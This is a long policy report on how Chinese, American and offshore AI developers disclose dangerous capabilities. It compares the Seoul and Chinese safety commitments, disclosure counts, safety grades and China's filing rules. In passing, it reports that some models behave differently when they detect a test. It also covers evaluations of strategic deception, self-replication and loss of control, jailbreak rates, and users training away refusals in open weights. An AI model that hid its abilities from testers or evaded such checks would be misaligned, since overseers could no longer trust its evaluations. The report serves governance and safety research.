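# Chinese and offshore AI developers and the lack of shared rules for disclosing dangerous capabilities

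## Dangerous capabilities, safety frameworks and kinds of disclosure

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, and choose whom to tell about the results. No international rule requires them to tell other countries. Chinese developers publish few test results and report mainly to their own government, while American and European developers work under a mix of voluntary commitments and recent laws. The models cross borders freely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, points out that harm may fall on a country other than the one where a developer built or trained the system.

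### What developers test for

A dangerous capability is a model ability that could enable severe harm, chiefly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or the model acting outside human control. The term includes abilities that a model refuses to use when asked. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the models usually retain the ability to carry them out.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, tested how well AI systems could find software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can exploit, in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in real programs so that they could check how many each system found. The systems searched the code using ordinary security tools, and Bengio and colleagues report that one of them found 77% of the planted flaws on its own. It also found flaws that nobody had planted,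 each a potential zero-day, meaning a vulnerability that the software's maker has not yet patched. Anyone can safely publish the score, but not the details of these unplanted flaws.

Other cyber tests are narrower. CyberGym checks whether a model can write an input that triggers a known vulnerability. Capture-the-flag contests ask the solver to break into a prepared system and find hidden information. Their difficulty varies widely, and one AI system placed in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students in 2025 but solved nothing in a professional one. These scores are now old, but the gap between them is still a reason not to treat any single score as a measure of a model's overall cyber capability.

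A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what thresholds it sets, and what it will do when a model reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the testing organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published frameworks, none of them Chinese. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, but they define them differently. OpenAI's "High" level for cybersecurity applies when a model automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. Under one of two definitions, its "Critical" level requires a model with tools to find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems, without human help. The threshold set by Magic, an American developer of coding models,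 includes a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker spends to discover new zero-days. Meta's refers to the cheap or fast discovery of flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find. One company can therefore announce that its model has crossed a threshold while another, with an equally able model, has nothing to announce under its own framework.

Tests are also better at showing that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A model may fail to break into a system because the testers gave it poor tools or poor instructions. Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which outsiders built better software around a model and drew out more cyber ability than the developer had measured before release. Some models behave differently when they detect a test. Scores can also be too high if the test questions have leaked into the training data. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety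 Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. If a disclosure rule requires developers to report results but not to test thoroughly, those who test less will have less to report.

### Four things a developer can disclose

"Disclosure" may refer to a model's capabilities, an incident, a software vulnerability or the model's weights. The audience may be the public, the developer's own state, a foreign state or the makers of the affected software. Their interests conflict, and telling one of them first often limits what the others may be told later.

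Capability disclosure means telling the public or an authority what a named model can do, with test results. Developers usually inform the public through a "system card", a document released alongside a model. Governments also have their own channels. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American and foreign models, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government's testing body. In China, providers go through "filing", in which they submit a security assessment and register their service with the authorities before public release. The voluntary channels leave much to the developer's discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, under which the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments when a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to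 public safety. The company decides what that information contains and does not commit to publishing the evaluation reports.

Developers have decent reasons for some of this reticence. A full transcript of a weapons test may contain the instructions that the test was meant to keep out of circulation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes redaction, tighter security for whoever receives high-risk reports, and non-disclosure agreements. Each of these lets a developer tell an outside party more by limiting what that party can pass on. In biology and chemistry, the constraint is partly legal. Researchers who run or publish a study of AI help with weapons risk breaching security laws or the treaties that ban those weapons, and states classify much of the relevant data. Disclosure is hardest when the recipient is a foreign government.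 *The Singapore Consensus* treats some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest between rivals, but warns that methods for drawing *more* dangerous abilities out of a model may be too sensitive to share. That leaves little to disclose beyond the fact that a model reached a threshold, and roughly on what kind of test. Even that could warn software makers to look for flaws before the model is released to the public.

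An incident report is a notice to an authority or another state that a model has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to reporting serious incidents to the EU AI Office. But the victims may be in another state, which then has the greatest need to know. Telling that state promptly can mean revealing which systems an attacker reached and how, perhaps while the home authority is still investigating and wants the details kept secret. If the attack used an unpatched flaw, a detailed public report could also show others how to repeat it, so the software's maker has to be told first. Yet Bengio and colleagues name the lack of incident reporting among the reasons it is hard to assess how well current safety practices work.

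The order in which people learn of a software vulnerability matters greatly, because anyone who knows about it before it is patched could leak it. Under a convention called coordinated disclosure, security researchers who find a flaw tell the software's maker first and publish only after a patch or a deadline. A government that learns early can warn its hospitals and power companies, or it can keep the flaw for its own intelligence services, and outsiders can seldom tell which it did. Telling a foreign state before the maker gives that state a potential weapon, and telling the public first gives it to everyone. Disclosing a model's ability to find vulnerabilities is easier than it looks, because the developer can state how many zero-days the model found without saying where they are.

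A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights are published so that anyone can download, run and modify it, which means publication reaches every audience at once. Publication is also permanent, because hosting sites can take a model down but cannot recall the copies. Users can train their copies to stop refusing requests without the developer seeing. A developer can show the weights to a government before publishing them, but cannot limit access to that government afterwards.

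Publishing a model's weights helps disclosure in one way, because foreign testers can download the model and examine it without anyone's permission. An open-weight model released without safety results may therefore be easier to check than a closed model with a long system card, which outsiders must take largely on trust. But they can do so only after the model, with any dangerous capability, has been released.

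Capabilities can also spread without a release of weights. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, with or without the owner's permission. The resulting model may have much of the stronger model's ability, but it comes with no test results.

### The developers

Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes open weights as central to the Chinese industry, with DeepSeek and Alibaba leading and the government providing support that may not last. American companies mostly keep their best models closed. The table also includes two offshore developers. Offshore developers build or operate outside the jurisdiction whose rules would otherwise bind them, and include firms that have relocated.

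| Developer | Country | Weights usually open? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | Mostly |
| Moonshot | China | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | Yes |
| MiniMax | China | Yes |
| ByteDance | China | Some models |
| Tencent | China | Some models |
| OpenAI | United States | Rarely |
| Anthropic | United States | No |
| Google DeepMind | United States and United Kingdom | Smaller models only |
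| Meta | United States | Some models |
| xAI | United States | Older models only |
| Manus | Singapore (founded in China) | No |
| HeyGen | United States (founded in China) | No |

### The claim that weak duties attract capabilities

Advocates of common rules often argue that their absence causes capabilities and vulnerabilities to move towards the developers and states with the weakest disclosure duties. This could happen in several ways. A company might relocate to escape a stricter rule, which economists call regulatory arbitrage. A developer that reports little might use distillation or open weights to acquire an ability that a developer that discloses more had tested and paid for. Someone who finds a vulnerability and has no duty to tell the software's maker might pass it to a state that will use it. And a developer with disclosure duties might cut them back, citing rivals that have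 none.

The design of the laws could also let some developers avoid duties. Several of the laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, to decide who has a duty. As Bengio and colleagues note, developers can now improve a model by using more computation when it answers, which a training threshold does not count. A distilled copy of a model might also fall below the threshold if it needs far less training than the original did.

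The best evidence for the claim would show timing and motive. For example, a company might move soon after a disclosure rule is introduced and give the rule as its reason, or a government might learn of a flaw before the maker does, and attackers linked to that government might then use it. Evidence that attackers prefer some models because their developers report and test little would also support the claim, but low prices and easy downloading would explain the same preference.

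It would be weakened if the most dangerous capabilities appeared first, and stayed longest, with the developers that disclose most, or if companies relocated for capital, customers or chips. There is already one such case involving chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers had been renting computing power on restricted chips through data centres abroad, until the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against the practice in November. Export controls are enough to explain this move offshore, without disclosure law.

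Counting incidents will not show which developers are more dangerous either. Developers that disclose more have longer public records of their own failures, so a raw count would make them look more dangerous than those that disclose little.

The United States has no binding federal disclosure law. The White House's policy framework of March 2026 imposes no obligations, and CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements (National Law Review, *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). In Congress, a House bill from June would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026), and a Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act may be the furthest-reaching proposal. It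 would mainly require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, one of the bill's two authors was still rewriting it and might go ahead without the other, according to Lau and colleagues.

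American developers have binding duties under some state laws, including California's, which partly fill the federal gap. The objection still weakens the claim, because "weakest" can mean different things. A Chinese provider must file with its government before release, which is more than any federal statute requires of an American one, but the public and foreign states learn very little from the filing. An American developer may publish a detailed system card without having any duty to report to the federal government. China therefore has the stricter duty if we count only what the state learns, though the order probably reverses for everyone else. The claim has to be tested separately for each audience. If leading capabilities do gather in the United States, the cause might be weak federal duties, or it might be that American companies have the most chips and money, which has nothing to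 do with disclosure.

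## The Seoul commitments of 2024 and the Chinese commitments beside them

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen AI companies had agreed to voluntary promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Seventeen Chinese companies then signed a domestic document that shares some of the wording, and four more companies joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025. These two documents are the closest that developers in different countries have come to common rules on dangerous capabilities, and neither is law.

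### What the Seoul signatories promised

The main promise is to write and publish a safety framework, and most of the text concerns what that framework should contain. Each company must set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close its models are to them. AGORA's archived *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lets each company choose its thresholds and base them on a model's capabilities, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or where people will use the model. The company must explain how it chose them and give examples of situations it would find intolerable. A closing note adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but does not name an assessor.

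If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue developing or deploying it only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below that threshold. If no safeguards can do this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The company makes both judgements itself. It could therefore release a model able to write zero-day exploits and still keep its promise, if it believed that refusals and monitoring reduced the risk enough. That would be hard to believe of an open-weight model, because users can train the refusals away. The Seoul text mentions weights only in connection with protecting them from theft before release, and has no clause on publishing them.

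The deadline for publishing a framework was the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld detail with "trusted actors", including the governments of the countries where they are headquartered, "as appropriate". A Chinese signatory that found a dangerous capability would therefore turn first to Beijing, and an American one to Washington. Signatories may tell other governments but are not asked to, so countries where attackers might use the model could learn only what the company chose to publish.

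### Which Chinese and Gulf signatories have published a framework

Three Chinese companies and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates have signed the Seoul commitments. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The last column gives the latest date for which an outside check is available.

| Signatory | Country | Signed | Published framework |
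|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (then Zhipu) | China | May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | China | February 2025 | None by December 2025 |
| 01.AI | China | February 2025 | None by December 2025 |
| G42 | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | Yes |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | May 2024 | None by December 2025 |

The entries for MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute come from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of developers that have published a framework. Any of the three could have published one in 2026 without the table showing it.

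The evidence on Z.ai conflicts. In a July 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, the company said it had published its framework and was putting it into practice. A table issued by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that November gave the same status, probably based on the company's own answer. METR's list the next month put Z.ai among the companies that had published nothing, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, also found no published framework. Z.ai may have an internal document, but under the Seoul commitments it promised to publish one.

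In the same survey, Z.ai also reported a written policy of notifying a regulator, though not the public, if tests showed that a model exceeded its threshold for unacceptable risk, even if it never released the model. OpenAI and xAI both said they had no written requirement to notify any outside body. If Z.ai's answer was accurate, the Chinese authorities had a better chance of hearing about a dangerous unreleased model than the American authorities did at the time. But later checks did not support the claim about the framework, which came from the same survey.

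A company can also act cautiously without a published framework. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for safety testing because the model had become better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Seoul commitments include this kind of check. But Z.ai had published no threshold, so outsiders could not know which test result would have stopped the release.

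G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, has published thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity. One biological threshold covers a model that could enable someone with only introductory biology to develop a weapon. The Technology Innovation Institute, also based in the United Arab Emirates, signed the same commitments on the same day but had published no framework by December 2025. Being outside American and European jurisdiction therefore does not determine whether a developer discloses. Mistral in France and Inflection AI in the United States were also on METR's list of signatories without a framework. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one, compared with twelve of the other seventeen, but three companies are too few to show much, and two of them had signed only ten months earlier.

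The commitments may still have had some effect on the companies that did publish. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. The Seoul deadline fell early that year and could explain part of the increase. Pressure from legislators could also explain part of it, since the EU and California were both adding such frameworks to their rules.

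### What the published frameworks commit companies to

Several of the companies that published a framework left out part of what they had promised in Seoul. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight, although all twelve companies had signed the clause that covers both. Only six frameworks contain both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The framework of the Canadian developer Cohere contains neither.

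SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, examined twelve frameworks more closely in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Its researchers started from practices in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and turned them into 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four dimensions:

- Risk identification: how a company looks for known and unknown dangers.
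- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and how it measures that risk.
- Risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they work.
- Risk governance: who makes decisions and who oversees them.

The researchers looked for supporting passages in each company's framework and gave it a percentage score on every criterion. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

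The scores are low partly because the standard comes from older industries that had decades to develop their practices. SaferAI therefore also calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best available practice would score 75%. Companies could close much of that gap without new science, by appointing a risk officer or giving internal auditors a role. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. In risk analysis, even the best available practice would score only 39%, which suggests that some of the methods do not exist yet.

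SaferAI explains why the texts are a poor guide to company decisions by first describing a framework that would make those decisions predictable. A company would first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm. It would then pair a measurable condition for danger with one for safeguards. For example, if a model passed a given test of hacking ability, its safeguards would have to block a given share of attempted misuse. If they fell short, the company would pause. An outsider who knew both results could work out what the company had to do.

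The actual frameworks seldom allow this. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps, including a pause in development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. They also tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance, and several measure risk relative to their competitors. Two executives could reach opposite decisions from the same framework and test results, and both could defend their choice from the text. The Seoul document leaves room for some of this vagueness, since its clauses use "as appropriate" four times.

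The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. The scores also go out of date quickly. METR's comparison from December 2025 used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* lists five later versions, up to 3.4. The Seoul text permits such changes if the company explains them publicly, but SaferAI found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification. It concludes that the frameworks are more useful to companies as internal tools than to outsiders who want to hold those companies to account.

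### The Chinese commitments

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, launched its AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek among the seventeen signatories. The three Chinese companies on the Seoul list, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, also signed.

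The signatories pledged to fund dedicated safety teams and to test their models rigorously, including by red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also promised stronger protection for data and for the hardware and software their systems run on, more transparency and outside oversight, and research on the safety of advanced AI. The pledges have no binding enforcement, but a ministry think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for testing. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. The reports were meant to help the Academy compile best practices for the industry. They also gave the Academy, which is close to the Chinese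 state, information about the companies that foreign governments did not get.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Chinese and Seoul texts and found similar commitments, sometimes in identical language. Both include red-teaming for severe threats and transparency about what models can and cannot do. The Chinese text goes further on protecting data and critical infrastructure. It also mentions safety measures for open-source projects, which matters because Chinese developers publish most of their weights. But it lacks the "red lines" at the centre of the Seoul text, meaning risk thresholds that a company should not cross and the steps it would take on reaching one. Singer suggests that the government wanted AI to boost the economy and may have seen red lines as too restrictive, after an earlier crackdown on technology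 companies did lasting damage.

That explanation can be only partial, because a state-backed Chinese laboratory adopted red lines soon afterwards. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It sets red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines as early warnings. Below the yellow line, a developer can deploy a model with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Past the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both. The laboratory has applied the framework to models from several developers, and *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) reports the latest round of this work.

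The Shanghai framework is closer than the Alliance's text to the Seoul commitments on thresholds and breaches. But it is guidance, and companies did not adopt it by signing the Alliance's pledges.

| Clause | Seoul commitments | AI Industry Alliance commitments | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Each company sets its own, for the risk left after safeguards | None; companies promise to identify and reduce risks | Red lines for intolerable risk, yellow lines as warnings |
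| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | General transparency; no framework required | The laboratory publishes test reports; companies have no duty to |
| On a breach | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the threshold | No equivalent clause | Suspend development, deployment or both |

### Whether these texts amount to a shared framework

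Most companies that make powerful models have signed either the Seoul commitments or the Chinese ones. Singer saw this as an emerging consensus on the need for safeguards, which could lay informal foundations for international rules while governments failed to agree on any. He noted that China often launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before joining an international one. For example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. By this interpretation, the Alliance's commitments were a step towards the Seoul commitments. The Academy's use of American frameworks as models is consistent with that.

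Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul text around the Paris summit. MiniMax and 01.AI did, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed by November 2025. The Seoul and Alliance commitments also overlap most on the least demanding measures, such as setting up a safety team and running red-team exercises. A company can do both without ever deciding which result would stop a release. Only the Seoul text has a clause on that decision.

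Even the companies that signed the Seoul commitments set their own thresholds. At the time of the summit, the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng, quoted in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), asked for thresholds that would be interoperable between companies and countries. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* says countries at Seoul agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, with proposals due before the French summit. Concordia AI judged that the Paris meeting failed to produce concrete safety protocols. Negotiators and testers now have a shared vocabulary that helps them understand one another, but it does not require a company in Hangzhou and one in San Francisco to stop at the same point.

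The texts give nobody the power to enforce the promises. Missing the deadline carried no penalty, and several signatories still had no framework ten months after it. Critics say the promises matter little for this reason and because outsiders cannot check them, but anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, and METR lists those that have. It is much harder to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outsider needs to know the threshold and to have either the company's test results or access to the model. Open weights provide the access, but if the developer has published no threshold, a foreign tester who finds a dangerous capability still cannot show that the developer broke a promise.

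Voluntary commitments can also become law. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but added that regulation would have to accompany them, and California and the EU have since built legal duties around safety frameworks. The Chinese pledges could also lead to regulation. Singer notes that an earlier self-discipline pledge from the Alliance, in 2019 and 2020, laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The Alliance has since introduced commitments for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and thirteen companies have signed them, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But a Chinese ministry will enforce any future Chinese rules, while California may hold American companies to their frameworks, and neither arrangement gives the other country a right to see the test results.

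## What Chinese developers publish and what Chinese law makes them file

Foreigners learn what a Chinese model can do mainly from what its developer chooses to publish. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, tried to measure how much nine companies publish: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. Chinese law makes such companies give their government considerably more information, but the required tests deal mostly with what a model will write and much less with what it could help an attacker do.

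### The SemiAnalysis count

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that the nine companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that SemiAnalysis found a published safety result for 31 of them, and that only nine had one available at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

| What the company published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
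| A safety result, at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| A safety result, after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Probably a general statement about safety, without a result | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

A result counted only if it was specific and belonged to a named model. It could concern toxic or otherwise harmful output, privacy, refusals, dangerous capabilities, or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. A general claim to have evaluated the model did not count. The 13 releases in neither the 31 nor the 813 are probably ones whose developers mentioned safety but gave no result that a reader could connect with the model.

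عرب 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, describes how researchers collected 741 product models and 116 research models and recorded each one's release date, licence and whether its weights were available. They then searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive conclusion about safety. If a company tested its flagship model and released smaller versions alongside it, they counted the result only for the flagship.

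That last rule lowers the percentage. A company that released one model in ten sizes and thoroughly tested only the largest would score 10%, while a company with a single model and a single toxicity score would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warns against ranking the companies by their percentages, because the companies name and divide their versions differently. The long period also lowers the overall percentage, because few developers anywhere published dangerous-capability tests in 2021 or 2022. Those early releases show little about how the companies behave now.

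There are also no comparable American figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or safety reports for some of their major models, but SemiAnalysis did not apply its rule to every size and version they released. An American percentage could be much higher than the Chinese one and still be low. The researchers could not see private tests and limited their conclusion to the documents they searched. Outsiders cannot verify any testing of the 813 releases, though some of the companies may have tested those models carefully.

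The report also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published dangerous-capability tests covering all of cyberattack, biology and loss of control. A company could have covered one of these areas and still failed this standard. But this finding is better evidence of a gap in disclosure than the 3.6%, because it does not depend on how anyone counts versions and it concerns the most capable models, where such tests matter most.

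The 22 late results matter more in China than elsewhere because so many of these companies publish their models' weights and cannot recall them if a test finds a problem after launch.

### What developers and Chinese testers publish

DeepSeek's public document on how it trains its models describes the company's safety work but doesn't show how any particular model performed. According to Arab 48, the document describes safety evaluations, adversarial testing and internal risk management systems. It also says the company uses automatic filters and human reviewers to deal with problems in its data, and admits that its models may produce false information.

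DeepSeek's technical papers are more informative. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* found a statistic in them that put a DeepSeek model's jailbreaking rate at up to three times that of equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek deserves credit for publishing such an unflattering figure. Its answer was a "risk control system". If that system works as a filter around DeepSeek's own service, it would not protect copies of the weights that people run on their own computers.

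DeepSeek has not kept up even this level of disclosure. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a proposal for Chinese policy, says the company released the weights of its V3.2 model without any documented safety testing. The proposal cites this as an example of a wider failure among leading Chinese companies to test for dangerous capabilities before release.

Some companies had begun to act more cautiously by the second half of 2026. Inferential Gap (2026), a newsletter, wrote in August that Z.ai had made two of the most significant frontier safety moves by a Chinese developer to date, in little more than a month. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot was curbing offensive cyber use of its Kimi models. A restriction like Moonshot's suggests to outsiders that the company takes the capability seriously,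 but does not show how strong the capability is. Foreign testers had to find that out themselves with Kimi K3.

SemiAnalysis looked for results in the developers' own documents, but Chinese institutions also test models built by others. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the most detailed results. Its first risk report, from July 2025, covered cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between models. No model crossed any of the laboratory's red lines, and none reached even the yellow line in cyberattack or uncontrolled AI research. Most models reached the yellow line in persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also reached it in biology and chemistry.

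The February 2026 round by Liu and colleagues returned to five of these areas: cyberattack, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It used more complex cyber scenarios and examined how agents can become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools. These reports go well beyond the toxicity and refusal scores that would satisfy SemiAnalysis's definition. But the July 2025 results on cyberattack are too old to reassure anyone about current models, and the laboratory usually tests a model after its developer has released it, so people in other countries can't rely on this work for a warning before release.

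Concordia AI's second public effort is the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. An August update found that the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The state's own testers publish less about individual models. In February 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which also followed up the Alliance's commitments, released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark. Concordia AI reports that the new version adds "frontier safety", a category that includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The Academy has historically removed company names from its results, so readers can see how Chinese models perform as a group but not how any particular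 model does. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark. In the first results, agents that run on personal devices rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's index compares Chinese developers with foreign companies, which SemiAnalysis does not do. An expert panel grades each company on a range of indicators. The table combines the December 2025 grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which are in the last three columns.

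| Developer | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D- | F |
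| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F | F |

None of the Chinese companies improved between the two editions, and DeepSeek fell to an F. But xAI in the United States and Mistral in France also failed, and both finished below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, so nationality does not explain all the low grades.

In the current harms category, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a C-, better than Meta, xAI or Mistral. Both failed in risk assessment, which covers how companies look for severe dangers. This is roughly what one would expect if Chinese regulators pressed companies hard about harmful content and left dangerous capabilities to the companies' discretion. But DeepSeek operates under the same rules and did badly in both categories, so the rules can't be the whole explanation.

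These grades do not independently confirm the SemiAnalysis count, because the panel relies heavily on what companies publish or report in a survey, and a company that tests in private will do badly on both measures. Another panel might weigh the categories differently. However, Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* quotes the December edition's view that binding rules on content labelling and incident reporting, together with voluntary technical standards, give Chinese companies "stronger baseline accountability" than Western ones on some indicators.

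### Security assessment and filing

Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes 2017 to early 2020 as a period of ambitious targets, heavy investment and minimal regulation for Chinese AI. China's main binding rules on chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023.

The Measures apply to companies that offer a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies and research institutes that develop models without offering them to the mainland public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include general chatbots, must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities.

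A provider checks its training data, its labelling of that data and the model's answers. It then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which passes the application to the national office. The tests come largely from *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service*, which the standards committee TC260 published in February 2024 and later turned into a national standard. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and failures in services that need special accuracy or reliability. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of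 those sampled.

The assessment's questions could include one about making a weapon, but a model that refuses to answer passes, whether or not it could have answered correctly. The assessment therefore reveals little about what the model could do if someone bypassed its refusals.

The Measures let officials look beyond test results by inspecting a service and requiring its provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, the rules for labelling it, and how the algorithm works. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, points out that this lets regulators learn about training even though the duties fall on whoever provides the service. He contrasts it with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with continuing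 access to a model during training so they could check whether it had crossed an agreed threshold. No Chinese rule gives an outside evaluator that role, and Amodei's proposal is not law in the United States either.

The filing process has become easier. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, recalls that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first applications. Those early approvals were essentially licences, but he says the process has since become more like registration. Companies still have to run many tests, mostly on political and social content, and spend many hours of staff time on them.

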